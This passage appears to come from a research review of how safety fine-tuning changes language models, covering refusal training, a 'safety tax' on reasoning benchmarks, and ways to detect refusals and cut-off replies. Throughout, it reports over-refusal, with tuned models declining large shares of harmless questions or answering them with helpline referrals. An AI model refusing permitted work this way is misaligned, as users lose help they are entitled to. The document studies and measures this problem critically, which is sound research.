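The measurements by Lyu and colleagues support a weaker claim, that the signal probably weakens at later positions without disappearing. On 256 sample refusals, the probability that base Llama models gave to the actual next token rose steeply after the opening and then leveled off. Lyu and colleagues argue that values around 0.5 are high for open-ended text, but at ε = 0.5 the formula gives a limit of C, which is no restriction, and a token with probability 0.5 still gets about half the largest possible push. They acknowledge that the assumption is idealized.

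*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) points to another cause. Early positions in a reply get more training signal than late ones, because early tokens feed into the prediction of every later token and the error on each of those predictions is passed back through them. This difference may well contribute, but it applies to worked solutions as much as to refusals, so it can't explain why safety behavior in particular would be concentrated in the opening. Kim and Kim's finding that models over-refuse less when the refusal statement comes last in the training replies is consistent with both explanations.

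### When the model writes its decision first

The part of a reply that determines whether a model answers can be longer than an apology. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) had two chat models write a short assessment of the user's intent, then the word "COMPLY" or "REFUSE", and then the reply. They rewarded the models for choosing the correct word. The KL divergence between the models before and after training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply. When the researchers filled in "REFUSE" themselves, even the untrained model's replies were always safe.

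Over-refusal more than doubled in both models. Llama 3.1 8B went from refusing 10.0% of safe XSTest prompts to refusing 20.4%, and Qwen3-8B went from 7.2% to 26.4%. Average scores on six ordinary tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, changed by half a point or less. But Ma and colleagues ran those tests as plain text to continue, without the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. They note that such scores are largely insensitive to safety training, so the stable average is weak evidence of what a user of the chat model would lose.

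They also found two ways that training can teach a model not to finish. A reward that checked only the decision word would have given full marks for "REFUSE" followed by nothing, so they required an actual reply. When they set a single length limit for a whole conversation, the model learned to write long replies to the easy early messages, which used up the limit and left later replies truncated or missing. A separate limit for each reply prevented this. The transcripts alone would have shown token-limit cut-offs, but not that training had caused them.

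Reasoning models can learn to begin their reasoning with a safety check. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this. Its average refusal rate on three sets of harmless prompts rose from 4.67% to 47.67%. Its MATH500 score stayed at about 93%, possibly because the training included mathematics problems and a step to protect reasoning. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered the refusal rate to 22.33%.

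### Refusals in the middle of a reply

If safety depends on the opening, little prevents a model from finishing a harmful answer once it has started one. Some researchers therefore train models to refuse partway through. Qi and colleagues built 256 examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. In half the cases, the refusal came straight after the request. In the rest, it followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, often cutting it off mid-sentence. The model was trained on the refusal but not on the harmful words before it. Ordinary instructions, with the model's own earlier replies as the targets, had 80% of the weight in training. Afterwards, the model diverged much more from the base model at later positions in harmful answers.

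Yuan and colleagues added a second term, which teaches the model to produce "sorry" as the next token at every position in the harmful answer. With r for the refusal and h for the harmful answer, the quantity that training minimizes is

−log p(r | x, h_<k) − Σ_t log p("sorry" | x, h_<t),

where k is a random cut-off point. A harmful answer of 300 tokens thus provides 300 lessons in breaking off, instead of one.

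This kind of training could also cut off valid answers. Apologies rarely interrupt an explanation in ordinary text, so the probability of one in the middle of an answer is normally tiny. Training raises that probability for harmful answers, and some of the increase may spread to harmless answers that the model represents similarly, as happens with refusals at the start. A half-finished solution to the carbon monoxide question shares much with half-finished instructions for making the gas. If the model writes "I cannot" at that point, it is likely to complete the refusal without giving the figure of 28 grams.

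Even a very small chance of breaking off would matter in a long reply. If a model had the same chance h of breaking off at every token, independently of what came before, the share of n-token answers it completed would be (1 − h)ⁿ.

| Chance of breaking off at each token (illustration) | 200-token answers intact | 5,000-token answers intact | 30,000-token answers intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 98% | 61% | 5% |
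| 0.00001 | 99.8% | 95% | 74% |

If the chance were 0.0001 per token, the problem would barely show up in a test with short answers, but more than a third of a reasoning model's 5,000-token answers would be lost. This calculation assumes that the risk is independent and equal at every token, which would not be true in practice. The risk would probably be higher around words such as "poisonous", and a reasoning model might recover and continue.

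The measured effects on ordinary tasks are small. Yuan and colleagues compared their method with standard safety fine-tuning in two base models, and with the official release in a model Meta had already tuned. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of general requests for which a judge model picks the tested model's reply over a reference model's.

| Model, and what it had before mid-reply training | GSM8K | MMLU | AlpacaEval |
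|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8×7B, standard safety fine-tuning | 55.0 → 55.8 | 63.0 → 63.6 | 92.0 → 91.7 |
| Llama 3 70B, standard safety fine-tuning | 78.6 → 77.6 | 70.2 → 70.4 | 97.0 → 96.3 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, official release | 91.6 → 89.0 | 78.4 → 77.6 | 97.8 → 94.3 |

In the two base models, mid-reply training lowered scores very little beyond any drop that standard safety fine-tuning may already have caused. The official Llama release lost more, but the mid-reply refusals may not be the cause, because any further fine-tuning can shift the scores of a finished chat model. Yuan and colleagues also used at most 500 questions per test, which gives a statistical error of at least 1.2 points on the GSM8K scores near 90%. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2-7B-Chat's AlpacaEval score fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Lyu and colleagues trained a variant that places the harmful passage inside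 a refusal, but their main results cover only safety.

These tests were poorly suited to detecting answers that broke off. Yuan and colleagues had the model pick the most probable token at every step, so a refusal with a probability of 0.0001 could never appear. Many chat services instead sample tokens according to their probabilities. The reported scores also don't separate answers that broke off from answers that were wrong. Finally, school arithmetic and multiple-choice questions need only short replies, whereas in the illustration, the serious losses occur in reasoning traces thousands of tokens long.

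## What safety training does to reasoning length and benchmark scores

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers a benchmark question, so safety training that makes it refuse or stop early could lower its scores more than an ordinary chat model's. In March 2025, Huang and colleagues measured the drop in scores by testing three reasoning models on the same benchmarks before and after safety fine-tuning.

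### The 2025 safety-tax experiment

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The last of these had been trained on the output of R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model. All three have 32 billion parameters and started from the same chat model, Qwen-32B-Instruct. The fine-tuning updated all the parameters, training each model to imitate 1,000 safety examples in five passes through the set.

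They did this separately with two datasets. They built the first, DirectRefusal, from harmful requests and refusals in a public collection called BeaverTails, inserting the same one-sentence reasoning trace before each refusal, "I should not answer this question!" For the second, they drew 1,000 harmful requests from SafeChain, another team's collection of about 40,000 examples with long reasoning traces. In one of these, a user asks for classified details of FBI investigations. The trace covers the user's possible motives, the law, the possible harm and how to reply politely before it reaches a refusal.

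| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 16.67% | 40.40% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.00% | 58.59% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.33% | 35.35% | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.00% | 51.52% | 87.4% | 30.8% |

The last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful BeaverTails prompts that drew a harmful reply, according to an automatic moderation model. DirectRefusal has an advantage here because its training requests come from the same collection.

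On GPQA, s1.1-32B answered 116 of 198 questions correctly before safety training, 70 after DirectRefusal and 102 after SafeChain. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 5 points if the runs are independent. DirectRefusal's loss of 23 points is far too large to be chance. SafeChain's loss of 7 points could be chance on GPQA alone, but the model also solved 21 fewer MATH500 problems and three fewer AIME problems after SafeChain.

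DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it, leaving s1.1-32B below the original chat model on all three exams. On MATH500, the tuned model scored 48.8%, compared with the chat model's 65.2%. If safety training had only switched off the long reasoning, the score should have fallen to about the chat model's level. The chat model works through problems in its replies, and the tuned model may have stopped doing that too.

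The other two models also lost accuracy. LIMO-32B had the worst tradeoff from SafeChain. Its GPQA score fell by eight points, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

### Refused, cut short or wrong

Huang and colleagues do not report how long the models reasoned on these exams or how many questions they refused. Their experiment shows that safety fine-tuning lowered the scores, but it does not establish that truncation caused the drop.

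Refusals alone could explain the lower scores. If a model refuses a share r of typical questions and answers the rest as well as before, its score falls from a to a(1 − r). The model trained on DirectRefusal would have to refuse 40% of GPQA questions and 47% of MATH500 questions for refusals to explain its results. Such rates are plausible even for science and mathematics, since the Llama 3 model that Xue and colleagues trained on refusals and Alpaca instructions refused 95.8% of school arithmetic problems, and DirectRefusal contains no ordinary instructions. Early stopping or mistakes in complete solutions could also produce the same scores.

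The paper's only evidence on reasoning length is a single example. Huang and colleagues asked the original and safety-tuned versions of s1.1-32B for "the f word" in Spanish, which they treat as a harmful question, and printed shortened versions of the traces. They cut 731 words from the middle of the original model's trace but only 211 from that of the SafeChain version, which failed to find the word. The DirectRefusal version wrote its one sentence of reasoning and refused. A question about swearing may affect a safety-tuned model quite differently from a question about quantum mechanics.

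### The same model, measured again

In February 2026, Xie, Huang and colleagues repeated the training of s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, with the same number of passes and the same learning rate (the size of each training step). GPQA fell from 60.1% to 35.4%, almost the same drop as in 2025. MATH500 fell from 92.6% to 74.4%, a much smaller drop than in 2025. The 2026 tuned model solved 372 of the 500 MATH500 problems and the 2025 one solved 244, a gap that sampling error cannot explain. Tiansheng Huang is an author of both papers, so this was not a fully independent check.

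The scoring may explain part of the gap. In 2026, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini grade the replies, and it can accept answers in unusual formats that a fixed rule would miss. If DirectRefusal disturbed the format of the replies, such a rule would have counted some correct solutions as failures. Two training runs on the same data can also produce different results, and neither paper repeats a run to measure the variation.

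The 2026 tests allowed only 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together. That limit probably lowered the original model's score on AIME, where it solved 8 of 30 problems, compared with 12 in 2025. A tight limit tends to hide a safety tax because it lowers the original model's score more than that of a tuned model that writes less.

The tuned model's score on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, fell from 94.1% to 58.1%, although it still solved 74.4% of the much harder MATH500 problems. Damage to its mathematical ability would be unlikely to affect easy problems most. Perhaps the model refused or skipped many of the GSM8K problems, which are short stories about people and money and so look more like ordinary user requests. Xie and colleagues don't report refusals on GSM8K, but they tested a smaller related model, s1.1-7B, on XSTest. After DirectRefusal, it refused about half of the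 safe prompts, up from none, often with the stock sentence from the training traces.

### Training sets that cost less

Two other safety datasets for reasoning models have a better reputation. STAR-1 has 1,000 examples with reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1. The traces quote the relevant part of a safety policy and plan the reply over several paragraphs. For example, when a user asks how to break into a gun safe, the trace cites a rule against assisting crimes and ends in a refusal. The other dataset, used to train the RealSafe-R1 models, has 15,000 safety examples, also with reasoning by DeepSeek-R1.

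*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2025) tested released models from the STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 projects. Before safety training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 58.4% across MATH500, AIME and the programming test LiveCodeBench. The STAR-1 version averaged 58.9% and the RealSafe-R1 version 58.3%. At 32 billion parameters, the averages were 73.5% before training, 70.6% for STAR-1 and 72.3% for RealSafe-R1, with most of the loss on AIME.

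Results for SafeChain are more mixed. Its creators had reported that it improved reasoning on some tests, and Huang and colleagues set out to check that claim. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, found that SafeChain barely changed the scores of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

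*SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) and *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found larger losses. The table lists their GPQA scores alongside those of the two 2025 models not yet shown.

| Model | Tested by | Before | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain | After STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Huang and colleagues | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.6% | – |
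| LIMO-32B | Huang and colleagues | 49.5% | 34.9% | 41.4% | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Jeung and colleagues | 54.6% | 38.9% | 49.5% | – |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Jeung and colleagues | 44.4% | 41.4% | 43.4% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | Mao and colleagues | 57.3% | – | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Mao and colleagues | 63.1% | – | 57.6% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Mao and colleagues | 65.7% | – | 54.3% | 54.6% |

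DirectRefusal lowered scores by about 15 points in three of the four models here, but by only 3 in the Llama model. SafeChain lowered scores by 1 to 5 points in the DeepSeek models and by 5 to 11 in the others. Huang and colleagues suggest that the DeepSeek models lost less because a DeepSeek model wrote SafeChain's traces, so the traces resemble what these models would write anyway. STAR-1 fits the same pattern, with little loss in the DeepSeek models and losses of 7 and 11 points in the two larger Qwen3 models. Xie and colleagues have since based a training method on the same explanation, that a distribution shift causes the loss.

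Most of these numbers come from papers that promote a rival method and use the older datasets as baselines, so their authors had little reason to tune the older methods well. A small drop in benchmark scores can also mean that the training did very little. In tests by Mao and colleagues, SafeChain slightly raised the rate at which harmful requests to Qwen3-8B succeeded, from 41.7% to 42.3%, while STAR-1 lowered it to 16.2%.

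Jeung and colleagues also found that MMLU scores barely changed. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 52.5% before training, 52.7% after DirectRefusal and 52.9% after SafeChain, while its AIME score fell from 46.7% to 26.7% after DirectRefusal. The model did worse on MMLU than on GPQA, which is far harder, and this would be odd if it had reasoned at length on both. The model probably answered the MMLU questions with little or no reasoning, in which case the test could not have detected a change in its reasoning.

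### Does safety reasoning need to be long?

DirectRefusal and SafeChain differ in more than the length of their traces. SafeChain's traces vary with the request and discuss its content, while DirectRefusal's trace never mentions the request. The results for the two datasets therefore don't establish that safety examples need long traces to protect a model's reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning more carefully. They trained four models on 1,000 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones from XSTest, changing only the reasoning in the replies to the harmful requests. For the long version, DeepSeek-R1, instructed to refuse firmly, assessed the risks. For the short version, GPT-4o wrote a brief assessment, which made the examples about two-fifths as long as the long ones. The third version had no reasoning, only a fixed apology.

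Each cell in the table gives the average score on MATH500, AIME and LiveCodeBench. The number in parentheses is the percentage of harmful requests that still succeeded, averaged over plain requests and two kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

| Model | Before | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | Empty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.4 (63.3) | 58.9 (6.7) | 59.7 (7.3) | 58.4 (63.3) |
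| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.2 (60.0) | 41.9 (6.0) | 42.8 (6.0) | 44.3 (34.7) |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.0 (60.0) | 76.6 (6.7) | 77.0 (12.7) | 66.8 (1.3) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 73.5 (52.0) | 73.4 (3.3) | 75.3 (1.3) | 54.4 (26.7) |

Short reasoning preserved the scores at least as well as long reasoning in all four models, and it was about as safe in three of them. The Llama model lost four or five points whether the reasoning was short or long.

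The effects of empty reasoning varied by model and benchmark. In the 32-billion-parameter model, MATH500 fell from 92.2% to 52.2% and AIME from 71.7% to 52.5%, but the programming score rose slightly. In Qwen3-14B, the programming score fell from 63.9% to 25.9%, while AIME did not change. General damage to reasoning should have lowered every score. The 32-billion-parameter model also did no better on MATH500 than on AIME, whose problems are harder, so it could probably have solved many of the MATH500 problems it missed. It may have learned to leave its reasoning empty, and done so only on some types of prompt.

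Mao and colleagues found a similarly odd result with SAFEPATH. This method, proposed by Jeung and colleagues, trains a model to begin its reasoning about harmful requests with "Let's think about safety first" and leaves the rest of the reasoning alone. After this training, Qwen3-32B scored 60.4% on MATH500, down from 97.6%, but 70.3% on the harder AIME.

DirectRefusal's six-word trace is closer to the empty version than to the short one, which would partly explain why these results differ from those of the 2025 experiment. The learning rate may explain more of the difference. Zhang and colleagues tried several rates on the 7-billion-parameter model and found that 0.000005 gave the best balance, while much higher rates caused a marked decline in reasoning. Huang and colleagues had used 0.00005, ten times as high. A low rate is not sufficient, though, because the failures with empty reasoning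 occurred at a rate that was not unusually high.

A lack of harmless examples is less likely to explain the drop in exam scores. When Zhang and colleagues left out the 100 harmless XSTest prompts, exam scores stayed close to the original model's, but refusals of other safe XSTest prompts rose to as much as 54.7%.

### How much shorter the reasoning gets

Few studies have measured reasoning length on harmless questions. Mao and colleagues did so on GPQA Diamond and AIME, and found that STAR-1 training cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning from 7,554 tokens to 3,449. The model's GPQA score stayed at 57.3%, but its AIME score fell from 77.5% to 71.3%.

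So a model can lose more than half of its reasoning and keep its score on a difficult science exam. Reasoning models often check an answer several times after finding it, and removing the extra checks shortens the trace without truncating it. Real truncation could still explain the AIME result, because long competition problems give a model more chances to stop before it has finished. The result could equally reflect mistakes that the missing checks would have caught, as the s1 model caught one by recounting the letters in "raspberry".

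STAR-1's traces run to several paragraphs, which is far longer than DirectRefusal's single sentence but still short compared with 7,554 tokens. Training on them may teach models to finish sooner in general. Jeung and colleagues report that models also replied faster after DirectRefusal, which they attribute to training that rejects requests without extended reasoning. Reply time is a less precise measure than length on each exam, because a few instant refusals can lower the average as much as a general shortening of every trace.

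### Over-refusal after the same training

Safety training can make a model refuse much more often without lowering its benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the 7- and 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek models refused safe XSTest prompts, and *STAR-S* (2026) covers the 14-billion-parameter version. All the models in the table are versions of R1-Distill-Qwen.

| Safety training | 7B, Zhang and colleagues | 14B, *STAR-S* | 32B, Zhang and colleagues |
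|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | – | 2.0% |
| SafeChain | – | 1.2% | – |
| STAR-1 | 34.0% | 14.4% | 12.4% |
| RealSafe-R1 | 36.0% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

The larger models refused much less often than the smallest one. At 7 billion parameters, STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 barely changed average exam scores, but both models refused about a third of the safe prompts.

XSTest prompts contain alarming words, which most exam questions do not, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for GPQA. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested models on 500 requests from Alpaca, most of which are everyday tasks. After training with Reasoning-to-Defend (R2D), the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model refused 38.2% of them, up from 4.0%, and Qwen3-8B refused 71.8%, up from 11.8%. R2D also lowered the DeepSeek model's scores on AIME, MATH500 and GPQA. SafeChain did not lower those scores, and the DeepSeek model trained with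 it refused 9.6% of the Alpaca requests. The method that caused the most needless refusals also lowered exam scores the most, as would be expected if the model had begun refusing exam questions.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) counted refusals on seven ordinary tests, including GPQA Diamond, MMLU and GSM8K. Models trained with "Deep Alignment", a form of mid-reply refusal training, often refused these harmless questions at double-digit rates. The small changes in GSM8K and MMLU scores that Yuan and colleagues found after mid-reply training therefore may not hold for every version of the method.

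### MMLU and refusals in chat models

Ordinary chat models don't write long reasoning traces, so safety training has less reasoning to cut short. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) gave further safety training to four finished chat models: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B. They used direct preference training on pairs of replies to the same request. Each pair contained a safe reply from another model, marked as better, and an unsafe reply from the model being trained.

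Scores on a collection of mostly multiple-choice tests barely changed with up to about 6,500 pairs, but Llama 3.1 70B did much worse on a version of MMLU where the model has to write out the answer. This version used ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a reply shares with the correct option, so a correct answer in different words loses marks and a refusal gets almost none.

Refusals seem to have been part of the cause. When trained on close to 4,000 pairs, Llama 3.1 70B refused over 20% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, while the other three models' refusal rates stayed fairly stable. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained the two largest models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, at ten times the learning rate of the smaller ones, but Qwen did not become more likely to refuse.

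Two of the models were then trained on much larger datasets. With 50,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 35% of the main OR-Bench set and 70% of its hard subset. Its written MMLU answers got worse, but its multiple-choice average stayed fairly stable. Qwen 2.5 72B refused no more than before, even with 100,000 examples, yet lost around 10% of its multiple-choice performance. The training mostly changed whether the Llama model would answer, but it seems to have made the Qwen model's answers worse.

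*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) also reports a fall in MMLU scores without a rise in refusals, this time in a model that writes a reasoning trace. The researchers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B on about 7,000 dangerous requests, many about suicide, drugs or weapons. The training replies refuse, offer a calming step and refer the user to help. The researchers wrote only 14 such replies and reused them across the dataset, and a separate model added a reasoning trace for each request.

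MMLU fell from 84.4% to 80.2%, with a sampling error of 0.3 points on each score. The MMLU scores came from a public test program whose standard version of the test compares the probabilities of the answer letters. If that version was used, refusals cannot have caused the fall. The score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, did not change by more than its sampling error.

Refusals of safe XSTest prompts fell from 13.2% to 3.6%, but the 3.6% may be too low. According to the same judge, the tuned model refused only 17% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, down from 59%, yet it complied with none of 403 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, which were scored by a different judge. Barmina and colleagues conclude that the training did not carry over well to unfamiliar kinds of request. The XSTest judge may also have mistaken some gentle, supportive refusals for help. If so, the true over-refusal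 rate is higher than 3.6%, and some users with harmless questions would have received a helpline number instead of an answer. The researchers read low-scoring replies from their own validation set and found harmless prompts that the model had treated as crises.

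## How to find out why a score fell

Two models can lose the same number of points on an exam for different reasons. One may refuse questions that it used to answer correctly, while the other answers everything but makes more mistakes. To tell these cases apart, a tester has to save each model's replies from before and after tuning and compare them question by question.

The tester needs to run both models on the exam with the same prompts, length limit and scorer. The tester then gives each reply one of five labels.

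| Label | The reply |
|---|---|
| Answered | gives a final answer, right or wrong |
| Refused | declines the question |
| Partial | discusses the question but commits to no answer |
| Cut off | ends, or stops reasoning, before it reaches an answer |
| Unreadable | is garbled, in the wrong language or in a format the scorer cannot read |

The safest first step is to look for a final answer, because a reply such as "I can't be certain, but B fits best" contains a typical refusal phrase but still answers the question.

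Testers often leave out a label for replies that neither refuse nor comply, which can distort the results. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a native speaker checked 74 replies to safety prompts in Somali and found 41 refusals, 6 replies that complied and 27 that did neither, because they were incoherent or in another language. With only two labels, those 27 would have been miscounted as refusals or answers.

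### Missing answers and wrong answers

When a non-answer earns no marks, a simple identity holds:

score = share answered × accuracy among answered.

Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, and the original model answers them all and gets 700 right. After safety fine-tuning, the model leaves 100 questions unanswered and gets 612 right, 88 fewer than before. Its score of 61.2% is the share of questions it answered (90%) multiplied by its accuracy on those questions (612/900, or 68%).

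The identity suggests a way to divide up the loss. If the 100 unanswered questions were typical, the original model would have gotten 70% of them right, so non-answers cost 70 marks. The other 18 come from the fall in accuracy from 70% to 68% on the remaining 900 questions. But the tester has the original model's replies and doesn't need to assume that the questions were typical. Suppose the count looks like this:

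| | Tuned model right | Tuned model wrong | Tuned model gave no answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 590 | 30 | 80 | 700 |
| Original model wrong | 22 | 258 | 20 | 300 |
| Total | 612 | 288 | 100 | 1,000 |

Of the 100 questions that the tuned model didn't answer, the original model got 80 right, so non-answers account for 80 lost marks, not 70. On the 900 questions that the tuned model did answer, the original model got 620 right and the tuned model 612. Wrong answers therefore account for a net loss of only 8 marks, less than half of the loss calculated from the identity.

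The identity gives the wrong split because it works with averages and cannot reflect which questions went unanswered. For question i, let p_i be the original model's chance of getting it right, u_i the tuned model's chance of giving no answer, and q_i its accuracy when it does answer. The expected loss on that question is

p_i − (1 − u_i) q_i = u_i p_i + (1 − u_i)(p_i − q_i).

The term u_i p_i is the loss from missing answers, and the rest is the loss from less accurate answers. In the example, adding up u_i p_i over all the questions gives 80. The identity instead multiplies the averages of u and p, which gives 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 70. The difference is the number of questions times the covariance of u and p, which measures whether the unanswered questions were easier or harder than average for the original model.

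Token-limit cut-offs tend to fall on hard questions with long solutions. The original model would have missed many of these questions anyway, so the identity will usually overestimate how much the cut-offs lowered the score. Refusals depend more on a question's wording than on its difficulty. If a model refuses easy word problems because they look like everyday requests, the identity underestimates how much the refusals lowered the score.

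Counting a model's refusals shows the most they could have lowered its score, even without the original model's replies for comparison. *SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 24,860 multiple-choice questions about law and safety. It used a text pattern to extract each answer and divided the number of correct answers by the total number of questions, so a refusal counted as wrong. Vicuna-7B refused the most questions, 721, or 2.9% of the total. If it had answered all of them correctly, its score would have risen only from 45.1% to 48.0%. Refusals were therefore not the main reason for its low score, at least if the count caught most of them.

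### Detecting a refusal

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm unable to". This can flag replies that aren't refusals, which lowers precision (the share of flagged replies that are refusals). It can also miss refusals worded differently, which lowers recall (the share of refusals that are flagged).

A phrase list that detects refusals well for one set of models and questions may fail on another. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), people checked 504 replies and found that the list raised no false alarms and caught 98.5% of refusals. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), Quan, Hao and colleagues tested whether models would design toxic proteins. They found that a phrase list missed 41 of 94 refusals, although 93% of the replies it flagged were refusals. Fine-tuning can change how a model words its refusals, so testers need to check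 the list again afterwards.

The position of the refusal phrase matters too. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) describes a check of 67 replies that a filter had flagged in a study of national bias. All 54 replies that opened with a refusal phrase were refusals, but 4 of the 13 where the phrase came later were substantive answers. The filter also wrongly flagged one more reply once it treated different apostrophe characters as the same. The check covered only flagged replies. To estimate how many refusals the filter missed, a tester also has to read a sample of unflagged replies.

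Raw agreement between a detector and human readers can look better than it is, because two labelers who guess will often agree. Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a phrase filter agreed with the majority of three human readers on 80% of 200 replies. The filter labeled half of the replies as refusals, so chance agreement was 50%, and κ = (0.80 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.60. It found more refusals than the readers did.

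Many researchers now have a language model judge each reply instead, or use a smaller model trained for the job, such as WildGuard. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) checks WildGuard and a phrase list against human labels. Kim and Kim did the same for WildGuard and for a Llama judge given either lenient or strict instructions.

| Detector | Tested by | κ with human labels |
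|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | Quan and colleagues | 0.54 |
| Phrase list | *Defensive Refusal Bias* | 0.60 |
| Phrase list | Joad and colleagues | 0.80 |
| WildGuard | Joad and colleagues | 0.93 |
| WildGuard | Kim and Kim | 0.60 |
| Llama judge, lenient instructions | Kim and Kim | 0.48 |
| Llama judge, strict instructions | Kim and Kim | 0.81 |

WildGuard's κ was 0.93 in one study and 0.60 in the other, probably because the human readers applied different standards. Kim and Kim's five readers counted a reply as compliant only if it did what the user asked. Some replies seemed helpful but deflected the question or buried it in warnings, which Kim and Kim call "pseudo-compliance". WildGuard and the lenient judge counted many of these partial answers as compliant. Each reader labeled a different set of 110 replies, so we can't tell from the study how often two people would have agreed.

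Partial answers are also the hardest category to label in other studies. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), three judge models labeled translations and summaries of sensitive court material. They agreed almost perfectly on refusals (κ of about 0.98) but less well on added disclaimers (0.75 to 0.80). The researchers gave up on measuring whether a model had sanitized the text because the judges could not score it consistently. An exam question with fixed options avoids most of this problem, since the reply either picks an option or doesn't.

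Judges seem to mislabel acceptable replies as refusals more often than they miss real refusals. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a human reader checked 89 replies where two judges agreed and disagreed with them on 8. In 7 of those 8, the judges had called an acceptable reply a refusal. The sample favored difficult cases, so the usual error rate is probably lower. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) found a larger problem with a small judge, a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. The test asked models survey questions with numbered answers. Three people read 500 replies that the judge had labeled as refusals and found, by majority vote, that 136 (27.2%) contained an answer. Typically the tested model said it had no data or personal opinions, then gave a number.

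Such errors can look like an effect of safety training. Zahraei and colleagues extended the check to all the replies, using a rule they had tested against the human labels. With this rule, the measured extra refusals on sensitive questions fell from 20.5 percentage points to 1.9 for one small model, FANAR-1.9B. The average over all 26 models fell much less, from 7.3 to 6.2 points.

A second judge is a useful check but cannot replace human readers. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), two judges labelled 7,200 replies in six languages as "refusal", "comply" or "unusable". Their κ was at least 0.86 in every language, but in Telugu the main judge's κ with a native speaker was only 0.56. Four prompts produced 46 of the 68 disagreements, so a few ambiguous questions can make the labels for a whole language unreliable.

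Al Hasan and Biswas also found close agreement between two judges on over-refusal, with a κ of 0.847. One of the researchers then read 50 replies on which the judges had disagreed, and reported agreeing with one judge on 47 and the other on 41. If each reply had one label that could match only one judge, those counts would total at most 50. They must therefore come from a looser comparison, perhaps one that counted both refusals and harmless answers as "safe", so we can't use them to tell which judge is better at recognizing refusals.

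### Detecting a cut-off

Programs that run language models usually record why each reply ended. The common reasons are that the model produced its end marker or that the reply reached the token limit. Some services also record when a filter blocked the text. This record is the most direct way to tell whether the model ended a reply or the token limit cut it off.

The recorded reason a reply ended needs to be read alongside the reply itself. A reply that hit the length limit may still contain the full answer if the model gave it and then kept writing. A model may also produce an end marker halfway through a solution. Many test programs end a reply when a chosen piece of text appears, such as "Question:", to keep the model from inventing further exam questions. If the model writes that text in the middle of its reasoning, the program cuts the reply short and may record a normal ending.

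A tight length limit can hide a safety tax or even make it look like a gain. Qwen3-8B's reasoning averaged 7,554 tokens before STAR-1 training and 3,449 after it. A 5,000-token limit would probably have cut off many more of the original model's replies, so safety training might have seemed to improve the model. If training makes replies longer, a tight limit can make cut-offs look like lost ability. Rerunning the cut-off questions with a higher limit shows how many of them the model then answers.

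### Length and similarity

Comparing reply lengths before and after training can reveal changes that labels miss. An average hides most of these changes, so it is better to plot the whole distribution. A cluster of very short replies suggests refusals, a cluster at the length limit suggests truncation, and a shift in the whole distribution suggests that the model has become briefer or wordier on every question. For a reasoning model, the tester should measure the reasoning trace and the final reply separately.

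Length alone is a poor way to detect refusals. The filter in *Refusal Is Not Scored* also flagged any reply under 50 characters, but this rule caught nothing that the phrase list had missed. A short reply may be a correct answer, and some refusals include several paragraphs of explanation.

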